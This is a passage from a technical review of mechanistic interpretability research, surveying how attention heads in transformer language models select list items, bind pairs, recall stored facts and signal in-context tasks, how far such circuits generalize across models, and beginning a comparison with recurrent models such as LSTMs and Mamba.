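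The fixed list of retrieval heads is therefore a useful summary of which heads can copy, but a poor guide to which ones a model needs for a given token. Masking the 20 heads with the highest average scores will miss some that matter at each step.

### Selecting items from a list

Copying heads must first find the text to copy, and the question may describe that text without using any of its words. For example, the request "find the fruit" doesn't contain the word "peach". In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) found heads in Llama-70B that match items in a list against such a description. Most are in the middle of the model's 80 layers, including their main example, head 19 in layer 35 (L35H19).

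The researchers asked the model for the fruit in a list in one prompt, and for the vehicle in a different list that also contained a fruit in a second prompt. When they patched L35H19's query at the final position from the first prompt into the second, the head attended to the second list's fruit instead of its vehicle. Patching a single head often didn't change the answer, because other heads still carried the original request. They therefore trained a mask to select a small group of heads whose queries, patched together, made the model choose the fruit.

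This selected 79 heads, under 2% of the total. Patching their queries changed the answer as intended in 86.3% of new cases. The same heads worked almost as well for finding a person by profession (83.6%), less well for nationality (50.4%), and almost never for finding a rhyme (4.1%), so they handle many kinds of meaning but not sound.

Patching still worked about 80% of the time when the first list contained nothing that matched its question, which suggests that the queries carry a description of what to find rather than the answer from the first prompt. Adding the queries for "fruit" and "vehicle" together made the model choose a fruit or a vehicle in 65% of cases. When the researchers patched the query and also swapped the keys of two items in the second list, the model chose the wrong one of the two in 78.3% of cases, which confirms that the keys carry what each item is. In the image experiments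 described earlier, Gandikota and colleagues found a similar division, with the request in the queries and the layout in the keys.

Sen Sharma and colleagues also tested whether the model needs these heads by letting them attend only to the first token from the final position. Accuracy on questions the model had answered correctly fell to 22.5%, while restricting random heads in the same way left it at 99.6%. The model depended less on the heads found for two other list tasks, with similar tests leaving accuracy at 89.8% for counting matching items and 98.6% for checking whether one exists.

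Filter heads also differ from several known kinds of head. Patching the queries of 79 induction heads never produced the intended answer. Patching those of 79 function vector heads, whose outputs indicate which task a prompt demonstrates, produced it in only 0.2% of cases. This supports the idea that heads specialise, although filter heads have a broader role than copying a particular kind of text.

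How much the model uses filter heads for the same request depends on whether the question comes before or after the list. If the question comes first, patching the filter heads' queries has almost no effect. The model can then check each item as it reads it and store the result at that item's position. To test this, the researchers replaced the internal states of every item with states from runs that had asked other questions, arranged so that only one item had matched the question in its own run. When they patched the final positions in the early to middle layers, the model chose that item even though it matched neither of the two questions involved. The same patch had little influence when the question came after the list.

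### Finding which items belong together

To answer a question such as "Who loves pie?", a model must know which person and food belong together. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studies how models retrieve such pairs. Earlier work suggested that a model finds the position of the group containing "pie" and then reads the name from that group. The paper tests this positional mechanism against two alternatives. A lexical mechanism looks up the item paired with the word in the question, and a reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer's own token.

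They designed pairs of prompts for which each mechanism predicts a different answer after patching. In their example, the original prompt says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. The second prompt pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks what Ann loves. The researchers copy the residual stream at the final position from the second run into the original one. The possible answers are:

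- "Jam", if the patch carries a position, because the second prompt asks about the second group and Joe's jam is in the second group of the original.
- "Ale", if it carries the word from the question, because Ann loves ale in the original.
- "Pie", if it carries a pointer to the answer in the second prompt.

All three mechanisms contributed in the nine models tested, which had 2 to 72 billion parameters. With 20 groups in the prompt, position almost alone determined the answer for the first and last groups. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms had more influence for groups in the middle, where position accounted for only about 20% of answers and many of the others were items from nearby groups. A model combining all three mechanisms predicted the language models' output probabilities with 95% agreement.

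The model needs the reflexive mechanism because a position can't attend to later ones. In "Tim loves tea", the position of "Tim" can't store information about tea, so the model can't answer "Who loves tea?" by looking for "tea" there. The position of "tea" can store information about Tim, so an earlier step has to retrieve a pointer to Tim from it, and a later step uses the pointer to find the name. Unlike a finished answer, the pointer fails if the name is missing from the prompt. The "pie" result alone can't distinguish the two, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran a separate experiment to confirm that the pointer exists.

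In the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B, this information is at the final position in layers 16 to 18, around the top of the middle third. The results change the account of how the model finds an answer, since it can use three different signals even for a simple question. They don't show which heads carry those signals, because the patches replaced the whole residual stream. Each signal could have its own heads, or the same heads could carry a mixture of all three.

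## Which heads fetch stored facts or signal the task?

The prompt "Beats Music is owned by" doesn't contain the answer, "Apple", so no head can copy it from there. The model has to get the answer from its parameters, and heads have to carry the stored information about Beats Music to the final position. Other heads carry more abstract information about the task. For example, after a few pairs of opposites, they signal that the next answer should be an opposite too.

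### When the subject and the relation arrive

Geva and colleagues studied facts that link a subject ("Beats Music") to an attribute ("Apple") through a relation ("is owned by"). They used about 1,200 prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, and about as many for GPT-J, which has 28 layers. They then blocked the final position from attending to either the subject or the other words, in windows of nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J.

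Blocking attention to the subject in the middle-upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, cut it by 35% to 45% and had the largest effect at earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore arrives before information about the subject, regardless of their order in the prompt.

With further experiments, they arrived at an account in three steps:

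1. The early layers add many facts about the subject to the vector at its last token ("Music").
2. The relation reaches the final position.
3. Heads in later layers use the relation to extract the right attribute from the subject's last token.

For the first step, they applied the logit lens to the subject's last token. At layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the top tokens for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". They then measured what share of the top 50 tokens occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Zeroing ten consecutive early MLP sublayers at this position cut the share by about 88%, while zeroing attention sublayers cut it by less than 30%. The MLP sublayers therefore seem to supply most of the facts. However, *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early attention contributes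 more than the MLPs at this position in Qwen-based models.

The third step needs its own evidence, because attention might copy over all the subject's facts and leave a later MLP sublayer to pick out "Apple". Geva and colleagues applied the unembedding to each attention sublayer's output at the final position and counted an extraction whenever the top token matched the model's final prediction. This happened in at least one layer for 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP sublayers. Blocking attention to the subject lowered the attention figure to 30.2%. When an extraction occurred, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so attention did more than pass on the most prominent fact.

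Some of the knowledge may be in the heads' weights. Geva and colleagues used each head's value and output matrices to work out which tokens it would promote if it attended to a given word. For 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, at least one head had the right answer among its top ten tokens for part of the subject's name. In GPT-2 XL, 150 heads held such links between subject and answer, mostly in layers 24 to 45 of 48, a range that starts in the middle third but extends almost to the top.

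### Several heads add up to one answer

The extraction test uses the output of a whole attention sublayer, which is the sum of its heads' outputs, and the top token of that sum need not be the top token of any single head. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) studied single heads in Pythia-2.8B, which has 32 layers. They wrote 106 prompts, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", covering ten relations.

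Because a head sums over the tokens it reads, they could divide its direct contribution to the right answer's logit into a part from the subject and a part from the relation. They averaged both parts over all prompts with the same relation and sorted the heads by the ratio:

- In a subject head, the part from the subject is more than ten times the part from the relation. These heads extract the same attributes whatever the question is. After "Michael Jordan is from the country of", some subject head still promotes "basketball".
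- In a relation head, the ratio is reversed. These heads promote many possible answers, such as a range of countries, without favouring the right one. Patching the top few did not reduce performance on average, which suggests that they carry little information about the subject.
- Mixed heads are the rest. They read both parts of the prompt, and often favour the right answer even when reading the relation. The words of the relation come after the subject, so they may already contain information about it.

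The MLP sublayers at the final position act much like relation heads. None of these components has to find the answer alone, because their contributions add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the heads change three logits as follows:

| | Italy | Rome | Albania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Relation heads | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Total | +4 | +2 | +2 |

"Italy" gets the highest total score, although neither group gives it a higher score than every alternative. In the real model, the top three tokens for this prompt were "Italy", "Albania" and "Rome", in that order, as we would expect if the model were adding two partly wrong sets of suggestions.

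This changes the third step of Geva and colleagues' account. The final position doesn't always need to use the relation to select one fact, because part of the selection can happen through addition. The two accounts are compatible, since the relation can still influence where a subject head attends. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) shows that the simplest version can work in principle, by constructing a model with one attention layer and no MLPs in which one relation head and one subject head produce the answer.

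Chughtai and colleagues found similar heads in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and other Pythia models, but they describe the boundary around mixed heads as fuzzy and don't measure how much each mechanism matters. Because they categorize heads by their direct contributions to the logits, they miss heads that act through later components. Among the heads they name, L13H31, a relation head for both sports and countries, is in the middle third of the model, while L22H17, a subject head that extracts "basketball" but no other sport, is just above it.

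### Heads that favour memory over context

Sometimes the prompt contradicts what the model has learned, as in "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". One head might promote "Warsaw" while another copies "London". *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) measured how much each head in Pythia-1.4B favoured one answer over the other. It identified L15H7, in the last layer of the middle third of this 24-layer model, as a memory head, meaning one that promotes the learned answer.

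Multiplying the head's value vectors by -0.7 raised the share of answers that followed the prompt from 26% to 86.2% and lowered the share of remembered answers from 43% to 4%. The test covered 62,992 combinations of country and false capital.

This shows that a single head can control the outcome, but it overstates the head's normal importance, because a negative factor reverses the head's output. The head then makes "Warsaw" less likely instead of merely not supporting it. Strengthening the head had a much smaller effect, raising the share of remembered answers only to about 50%.

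L15H7 seems to specialise in geography, like one of Chughtai and colleagues' subject heads, and is not a general switch between memory and context. It writes most strongly to directions that correspond to geographical words. When Yu and colleagues made the same change on CounterFact, a dataset of facts from many fields, both remembered and in-context answers became less common.

A head's role can reverse when the prompt changes. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, removed heads from a small Gemma model with 26 layers. When the prompt contained a false claim in a single sentence, removing L9H3 raised the probability of the false answer by 0.13. When a coherent paragraph supported the claim, removing the same head lowered that probability by 0.17. Of the four heads whose removal most favoured the false answer with the single sentence, two had the opposite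 effect when removed with the paragraph.

The effects of several heads weren't additive, either. Li and colleagues ranked interventions by how much each helped the model keep to its remembered answer after a misleading paragraph. Combining the best three raised the probability of that answer from 0.03 to 0.24, but the best ten raised it only to 0.14.

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the experiment on conflicting capitals with 31 models, but they tested the models' answers, not their attention heads. Rewording the question alone changed the share of remembered answers by up to 95 percentage points. Models also sometimes appeared to prefer the context only because they didn't know the fact. Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters named none of the test books' authors correctly even without a conflict, so they had no stored answer for the prompt to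 override. The label "memory head" therefore describes what a head does in one prompt format, and it needs retesting in any other.

### Which layers prepare the subject

The heads in these experiments read a vector that earlier layers have built. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, asked which layers that vector needs to pass through. They tested 2,000 prompts each in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, which has 36 layers. One prompt was "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", and they proceeded as follows:

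1. They took the vectors at Merkel's name after one layer and fed them, unchanged, to every higher layer at those positions. The earliest layer from which the model still answered "German" was layer 9, so the name needed no processing after that.
2. They looked for lower layers to skip. They fed the name's raw embedding straight into layer 4, and gave the skipped layers vectors from the same prompt about Bill Gates. The model still answered "German". When they tried to skip as far as layer 5, it gave Gates's language instead.
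3. They continued from the output of layer 4 and found that they could next skip to layer 8.

On average, the necessary processing was complete by about layer 5 in Llama and layer 8 in Qwen. It nearly always took several layers, but not always consecutive ones. In Qwen, 78.6% of the paths skipped at least one layer, compared with only 33.1% in Llama, so the word "non-contiguous" in the title fits Qwen much better.

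The researchers then let the search continue into higher layers. In about 80% of cases for both models, they found a different set of layers that was also enough. These alternatives were longer and ended at about layer 14 in Llama and layer 18 in Qwen. The models may never use them in an ordinary run. The search forces information through unusual routes, and Hochman and colleagues say the alternatives could be remnants of training.

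These results complicate the first of Geva and colleagues' three steps. They concern layers acting on the subject's own tokens, and suggest that a fact is not stored in one layer or one fixed block of layers. They don't identify which heads at the final position read the output of those layers, so they don't contradict the third step.

The results do suggest that later positions read the subject's vector at several depths. When the researchers gave Llama's higher layers the subject's finished vector but filled the lower layers with another person's vectors, the model answered correctly in only 55.5% of cases. In the rest, a correct answer also required information that later positions take from the subject's vector at an earlier stage. Some heads may therefore collect information about the subject well below the middle layers.

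### Heads that signal which task to do

Language models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. After "hot: cold, up: down, day: night, big:", a model should answer "small". To do this, it needs both the word "big" and the task shown by the examples, which is to give the opposite. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) found a small set of heads that bring information about the task to the final position.

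They first ran the model on many prompts *p* that demonstrate the same task *t* and averaged each head's output at the final position:

$$\bar a_h^{\,t} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_h(p)$$

The prompts contain different words, so averaging removes most of what is specific to each prompt and keeps whatever the head writes about the task.

They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that "hot" might go with "night", and ran the model again. This usually makes the task hard to infer. They replaced one head's output with its average and measured how much the probability of the right answer *y* rose:

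$$\text{effect}(h) = P\big(y \mid \tilde p,\; a_h := \bar a_h^{\,t}\big) - P\big(y \mid \tilde p\big)$$

Here *p̃* is the shuffled prompt. If the probability of "small" rises from 0.02 to 0.07, for example, the effect is 0.05. They averaged this effect over prompts and tasks and kept the heads with the largest averages. In GPT-J, they kept ten of 448 heads, most of them in the early-middle layers. These heads, called function vector heads, attend mainly to the answers in the examples.

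The function vector is the sum of the selected heads' average outputs:

$$v_t = \sum_{h \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a_h^{\,t}$$

Todd and colleagues tested this vector by adding it to the residual stream at the final position of a new prompt, about a third of the way up the model. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, and that of the 80-layer Llama 2 70B rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. Adding the average of GPT-J's whole hidden state instead raised its accuracy only to 9.5%. These figures cover only questions the model could answer with ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores.

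The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. Given the prompt 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means', GPT-J produced the opposite of the word 0.3% of the time without the vector for opposites and 67.7% of the time with it. This is evidence that the vector does not depend on the format of the original examples.

Adding the function vector in the late layers had much less effect. If the vector only raised the logits of likely answers, it should work there too, so it probably triggers computations in the layers that follow. A function vector head therefore gathers information about which task to do, and other components produce the answer.

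### What a function vector contains

A head's average output on a task includes output it would produce on any text. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) subtracts the head's expected output at the same token in general text, then uses the remainder to build function vectors.

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that such a vector works like a single example, blended from all those in the prompt. In the simplified transformer they analyse, a model with one example (*x*, *y*) predicts

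$$\hat y_{\text{new}} \propto y\,(x \cdot x_{\text{new}})$$

The prediction is always some multiple of *y*, however different the new input is. Dong and colleagues therefore predicted that one vector would fail on certain one-to-one mappings that no such formula can represent, and they found this failure in real language models. Adding several vectors to prompts with examples improved results. They took their vectors from the whole hidden state, not from selected heads, so the result applies to function vectors only by analogy.

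The examples may not count equally in the blend. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) compares examples that make the task clear with ambiguous ones. By swapping their keys, it shows that the keys cause the final position to attend more to the clear examples. This test covered only classification-style tasks.

*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) divides the selected heads into writers, which support the right answer, and cancellers, which oppose it. It also finds that the same components can support the answer in one task and oppose it in another. A head that causes the model to perform a task may not be the best place to look for the concept behind it. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) ranks heads by how similarly they represent a concept in different formats, such as open-ended and multiple-choice questions. The top 20 heads on this measure had almost no overlap with the top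 20 function vector heads, although both groups were in similar layers.

### Function vector heads or induction heads?

Induction heads are the older explanation of in-context learning. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to seven billion parameters. The paper gave every head two scores. One measured induction by the head's attention on repeated random tokens. The other used Todd and colleagues' method to measure the head's causal effect on tasks with examples.

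In seven models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function vector score had no heads in common. In the other five, the overlap was 5% to 15%. But the two scores are related. In most models, the function vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Removing the strongest induction heads can therefore also remove heads that carry function vectors.

To separate the effects of induction heads and function vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt mean-ablated heads of one kind while sparing the top 2% of the other. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples per prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as ablating random heads, while ablating function vector heads still reduced it substantially. This gap widened as the models grew. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered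 about equally.

The comparison somewhat favors function vector heads, because their score measures how much a head helps the model give the right answer after examples, which is close to what the final test measures. The induction score measures only where a head attends. Yin and Steinhardt chose the heads using 26 tasks and tested them on others, which guards against picking heads that suit particular tasks but doesn't remove this advantage. Still, the advantage can't explain why removing strong induction heads did no more harm than removing random ones.

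Much of the apparent conflict with Olsson and colleagues arises because they measured in-context learning differently, by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank in larger models. Copying helps a model predict names and phrases that recur in ordinary text, but it helps much less when the prompt doesn't contain the answer to "big".

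Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning induction helps models develop the more complex mechanism of function vector heads. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 in training, and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function vector heads had first scored highly for induction and then lost that behaviour, while no head changed in the other direction. Function vector heads with low induction scores were also important, which counts against another explanation the researchers consider, that these heads simply combine induction with something else. They propose removing induction heads during training to see whether function vector heads still develop.

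## What counts as the same mechanism in another model, and do transformers agree with one another?

L9H9 copies names in GPT-2 small, and L15H7 promotes remembered capitals in Pythia-1.4B. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same labels refer to unrelated heads, though other heads may do the same jobs. Before comparing transformers with recurrent networks, we need to know what counts as the same mechanism and how similar mechanisms are across transformers.

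### Four claims of sameness

In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott imagines a researcher who finds two heads, L4H1 and L4H2, that track noun phrases in Pythia-14M, which has six layers of four heads each. If someone trained the same model again from different random starting weights, the researcher could make four claims about the new model, listed here from strongest to weakest.

| Claim | What it predicts in the new model | Evidence it needs |
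|---|---|---|
| Same head index | L4H1 and L4H2 track noun phrases again | Tests of those two heads |
| Same relative depth | Some heads about two-thirds of the way up track noun phrases | The depth of such heads in several models, as a fraction of all layers |
| Same function | Some heads track noun phrases, at any depth | Interventions that have the same effect in both models |
| Same algorithm in different parts | The model goes through the same steps, but may divide the work differently among its components | Interventions on the connections, showing that the same information passes from step to step |

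The claim that two models share an algorithm is the weakest because it specifies the least about where the computation happens. But it is also the hardest to test, because the researcher has to show what each step passes to the next in both models.

The first claim fails because a layer adds up its heads' outputs, so the order of heads within it is arbitrary. Swapping all the weights of L4H1 and L4H2 changes the heads' labels but not what the model computes. Four heads can be ordered in 24 ways, so a model with six such layers has 24<sup>6</sup>, or about 191 million, equivalent numberings. Layer numbers do matter, because layer 4's input includes layer 3's output. Head numbers are comparable only between models that share a history, such as a model and its fine-tuned versions.

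Researchers therefore have to match heads by what they do. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) compares heads across retrained models by their attention patterns, which describe relations between tokens and so don't depend on how each model encodes information.

### Do heads form at the same depth?

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) looked for previous-token heads in four sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Each size had nine versions with different random seeds. At 16 points in training, Trott measured how much each head attended to the token just before the current one.

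The heads appeared at nearly the same point in training in all the models. A single curve fitted to all of them explained 95% of the variation in the strongest head's score, with the rise beginning between steps 512 and 2,000. The heads' depth was less consistent. In Pythia-14M, they tended to form in either layer 3 or layer 4, and agreement between model sizes was fairly low. The study measured only attention, so it doesn't show how much the models' predictions depended on these heads.

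The circuit for the sentences about Mary and John gives a rougher comparison. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found it again in GPT-2 Medium. The inhibition heads, which steer other heads away from the repeated name, are in layers 7 and 8 of 12 in GPT-2 small and layers 12 and 13 of 24 in GPT-2 Medium. The main name movers are in layers 9 and 10 in GPT-2 small and layers 14 to 19 in GPT-2 Medium. The inhibition heads come before the main name movers in both models, but both groups begin at a shallower relative depth in GPT-2 Medium.

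*Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether relative depth can predict which components matter. The researchers mapped importance scores from a one-billion-parameter Llama 3 model onto a three-billion-parameter one. They kept the top-ranked components intact, corrupted the rest, and measured how much of the larger model's performance survived at different circuit sizes. Matching layers by relative depth scored 0.25 on all six tasks, the same as a random mapping. For each task, a mapping learned from the other five scored between 0.31 and 0.51.

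Csordás and colleagues found that layers at the same relative depth match best between two Qwen models. Because that result concerns whole layers, depth can suggest which layers to search but not which heads in them matter. Even the learned mapping did poorly in Qwen 2.5, where its best scores on a multiple-choice task were 0.30 to 0.37, compared with 0.25 to 0.28 for a random mapping and 1.07 to 1.13 for circuits found directly in the target model.

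### The heads change while the steps remain

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters as they trained on 300 billion tokens. Heads changed function even within a single training run. In the 12-layer Pythia-160M, L4H6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. L5H9 was the main successor head, a type of head that promotes the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". It lost this behaviour near the end of training, just as L11H0 became better at it. The model's performance stayed stable through these changes.

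To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues used path patching on three steps of the Mary and John circuit. Induction and duplicate-token heads inform the inhibition heads, these inform the name movers, and the name movers act on the output together with heads that lower the score of repeated names. For each step, the researchers calculated

$$\text{share explained} = \frac{\text{effect of the expected heads on the next step}}{\text{effect of all heads on the next step}}$$

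Suppose, with invented numbers, that corrupting what the inhibition heads send to the name movers lowers the logit difference by 1.5, and corrupting what all earlier heads send to the name movers lowers it by 2.5. The inhibition heads' share is then 60%. In models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the measured shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step. They stayed fairly level once the circuit had formed.

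This is good evidence that different parts carry out the same algorithm, although with a share of 50%, half of the effect comes from heads that the researchers couldn't classify. The circuits also differed slightly between model sizes. Unlike those in the larger models, the circuit in Pythia-160M doesn't use duplicate-token heads. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 across four tasks, because more heads shared the same job. A head in a small model may therefore correspond to several in a large one.

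All these models have the same basic design and training data, which should make agreement more likely. The tasks were also simple enough for small models to do, and Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms.

### One set of heads for two tasks

A model could also reuse a mechanism for a different task. Merullo and colleagues compared the Mary and John task with questions about coloured objects. In a typical prompt, the model reads a list containing a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and has to give the colour of the pencil. They traced both circuits in GPT-2 Medium with path patching and kept the most important 2% of heads at each stage. Of the 32 heads in either circuit, 25 (78%) were in both.

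Both circuits detect a repeated word with induction and duplicate-token heads, and copy the answer with mover heads such as L15H14. They differ in how they select what to copy. In the names circuit, L12H3, L13H4 and L13H13 signal which name to ignore. In the colours circuit, L11H6, L11H7 and L12H15 bring information about the object in the question to the final position. All six of these heads are in the middle third of the model.

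The overlap was much lower for tasks that need other operations. A circuit for choosing a later year after "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" shared only three of its 18 components with the names circuit and four with the colours circuit. A circuit for recalling capital cities shared four of its 16 components with each of those two circuits. These counts include MLP sublayers, so they aren't directly comparable with the 78%, but they show that circuits for different tasks don't always overlap heavily.

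GPT-2 Medium answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly. Its three inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over right and wrong colours alike. Merullo and colleagues forced these heads to attend only to the two wrong colours, and did the same with L19H1, a head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7%. Changing only the three inhibition heads raised it to 81.5% and made the mover heads attend less to the wrong colours, as expected from the names circuit. This shows that the connection from inhibition heads to mover heads works in both tasks, but not that the model could have found the wrong colours itself, because the researchers had specified them.

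Shared heads are weaker evidence than this. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) points out that two tasks with the same answer format may share only the processing of the answer. The names and colours tasks both end by copying a word from the prompt, which could explain why they share mover heads.

Overlap also depends on the model and the method. Of the ten heads with the strongest direct effects on each task, five were the same for both tasks in GPT-2 Large and none were in GPT-2 XL, though several of GPT-2 XL's heads had the same function in both tasks. Li and Subramani compared pairs of tasks in other models and found a shared core of 45% to 88% with one way of scoring components, at a circuit size of 10%, and 11% to 31% with another, so a percentage overlap means little unless the method is also given.

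### Agreement between families

Some attention-head functions recur in separately developed models. Retrieval heads, for example, make up a similar small share of heads in four model families. But similar heads may be part of different algorithms.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, tested whether two models share an algorithm without first describing the algorithm. They made variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave its algorithm unchanged. They then checked whether a model's internal representations were more like those of its own variants than like those of another model. A score near 1 means the two models were indistinguishable by this comparison. On the Mary and John task, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but only 0.13 between the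 two families.

The method worked on a toy task for which the researchers had written six algorithms themselves. But in real models, a low score might partly reflect training differences unrelated to the algorithm. Models in the same family can also differ in what their heads do. In GPT-2 small, heads such as L10H7 lower the right name's score. Merullo and colleagues found that L19H1 in GPT-2 Medium instead lowers the wrong name's score, as do heads that Tigges and colleagues found in Pythia.

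### Factual recall in 17 transformers

The clearest disagreement between families concerns stored facts. Geva and colleagues' account, in which early MLP sublayers add facts to the subject's last token, came from GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* repeats such experiments on 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 facts that the model could complete. It compares attention and MLP sublayers at the subject's last token in three ways:

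- Restoration adds noise to the subject and then restores one sublayer's clean output. Early MLP sublayers had large effects in GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, while early attention had notably large effects in Qwen-2.5-1.5B.
- Severing restores the state at the subject's last token but keeps chosen sublayers at their corrupted values. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, severing the attention layers where the effects were most concentrated reduced the restoration effect by only 8%, compared with 84% for the MLP layers.
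- Knockout sets the outputs of five consecutive attention or MLP sublayers to zero, then counts how many of the top 50 tokens relate to the subject. Removing early MLP outputs caused large drops in GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, and removing early attention outputs caused a large drop in Qwen-2.5-1.5B.

The researchers trust knockout more than severing because information may bypass a severed attention layer. This is plausible, but restoration relies on noise and knockout relies on zero ablation, and both can mislead. The safer conclusion is that early attention contributes more in Qwen than in most of the GPT and Llama models. Whether it contributes more than Qwen's own MLP sublayers depends on the test.

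The division between families has exceptions too. Early attention also mattered in GPT-2 Large under restoration and in Llama-3.2-3B under knockout. DeepSeek's distilled models mostly resembled the Qwen or Llama models they were built on.

The pattern remained when the researchers used single-token subjects, so it doesn't seem to come from early attention in Qwen joining the pieces of a name. MLP size, number of heads, key-value sharing, and vocabulary size didn't explain it either. For example, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-14B both share keys and values between heads, yet they gave different results.

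The Qwen results mean that anyone making a claim about how transformers prepare a fact should name the models it is based on. Researchers who had studied only GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B could easily have concluded, because the two models agree, that transformers in general rely on early MLP sublayers to recall facts, but two families are a small sample. We can't tell from these results whether the later steps also differ, because the tests didn't cover which heads carry the answer to the final position.

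### What a comparison with recurrent models should show

A single transformer is a poor baseline for judging a recurrent model. If a recurrent model recalls facts differently from GPT-2 XL, the difference may be no larger than the one between GPT-2 XL and Qwen. The comparison should include several transformer families, and retrained copies where they exist, to show whether the recurrent model falls outside the range seen among transformers.

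A unit's function also needs a definition that doesn't depend on attention weights. Researchers can define it by what happens when they remove or patch the unit's output, using a task that all the models can do and the same prompts, corruption and metric in each. They should compare the result with what happens when they remove random units from the same layers. One random draw may not be enough. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), accuracy after random removals was nearly the same every time in OLMo 1B but varied widely in Pythia 1B. The paper recommends at least five draws when the effect is large or in an unexpected direction.

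A claim that two models use the same algorithm also needs evidence about how the steps connect. Researchers should change what one step passes to the next and check whether the later steps respond the same way in both models. Merullo and colleagues made this kind of comparison between two tasks in one model. Other researchers have found similar features in transformers and Mamba, but different algorithms can use the same features, so this doesn't establish that the algorithms match. The comparison should also include a case where the mechanisms ought to differ, such as the task with years in GPT-2 Medium. If that case scores just as high, the measure can't distinguish a shared mechanism from what any two language models have in common.

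## How do recurrent models carry information, and how can their parts be tested?

A recurrent model carries forward only a fixed-size state, so an early token can affect the prediction only if its information remains in the state through every later update. To test which parts of the model gather information, we need to know how an update works.

### Gates that keep or erase

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, dates from 1997. It controls its memory with gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that it recomputes at each token. The forget gate multiplies each component of the memory, so a value near 1 keeps the component and a value near 0 erases it. The input gate sets how much new content is added, and the output gate sets how much of the memory the rest of the network receives.

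An LSTM computes its gates from the current token and its own previous output, so it has to process a text one token at a time. *Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) explains that newer recurrent models compute the forget gate from the current input alone. This lets them process many positions in parallel during training.

Mamba, a state-space model, works this way. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, show that in the simplest case, where the memory *h* is a single number, the update is

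$$h_t = (1-g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t\,x_t$$

Here *x<sub>t</sub>* is the new input and *g<sub>t</sub>* is the gate. If the memory holds 5, the input is 10 and the gate is 0.2, the new memory is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6. A gate of 0 leaves the memory unchanged, and a gate of 1 replaces it with the input.

### Mamba-2 as attention without a softmax

Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, introduced Mamba-2, which divides each recurrent layer into heads. The state of each head is a matrix, *m*. In the notation of Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, a head updates its state as follows:

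$$m_t = a_t\, m_{t-1} + B_t x_t^{\top}$$

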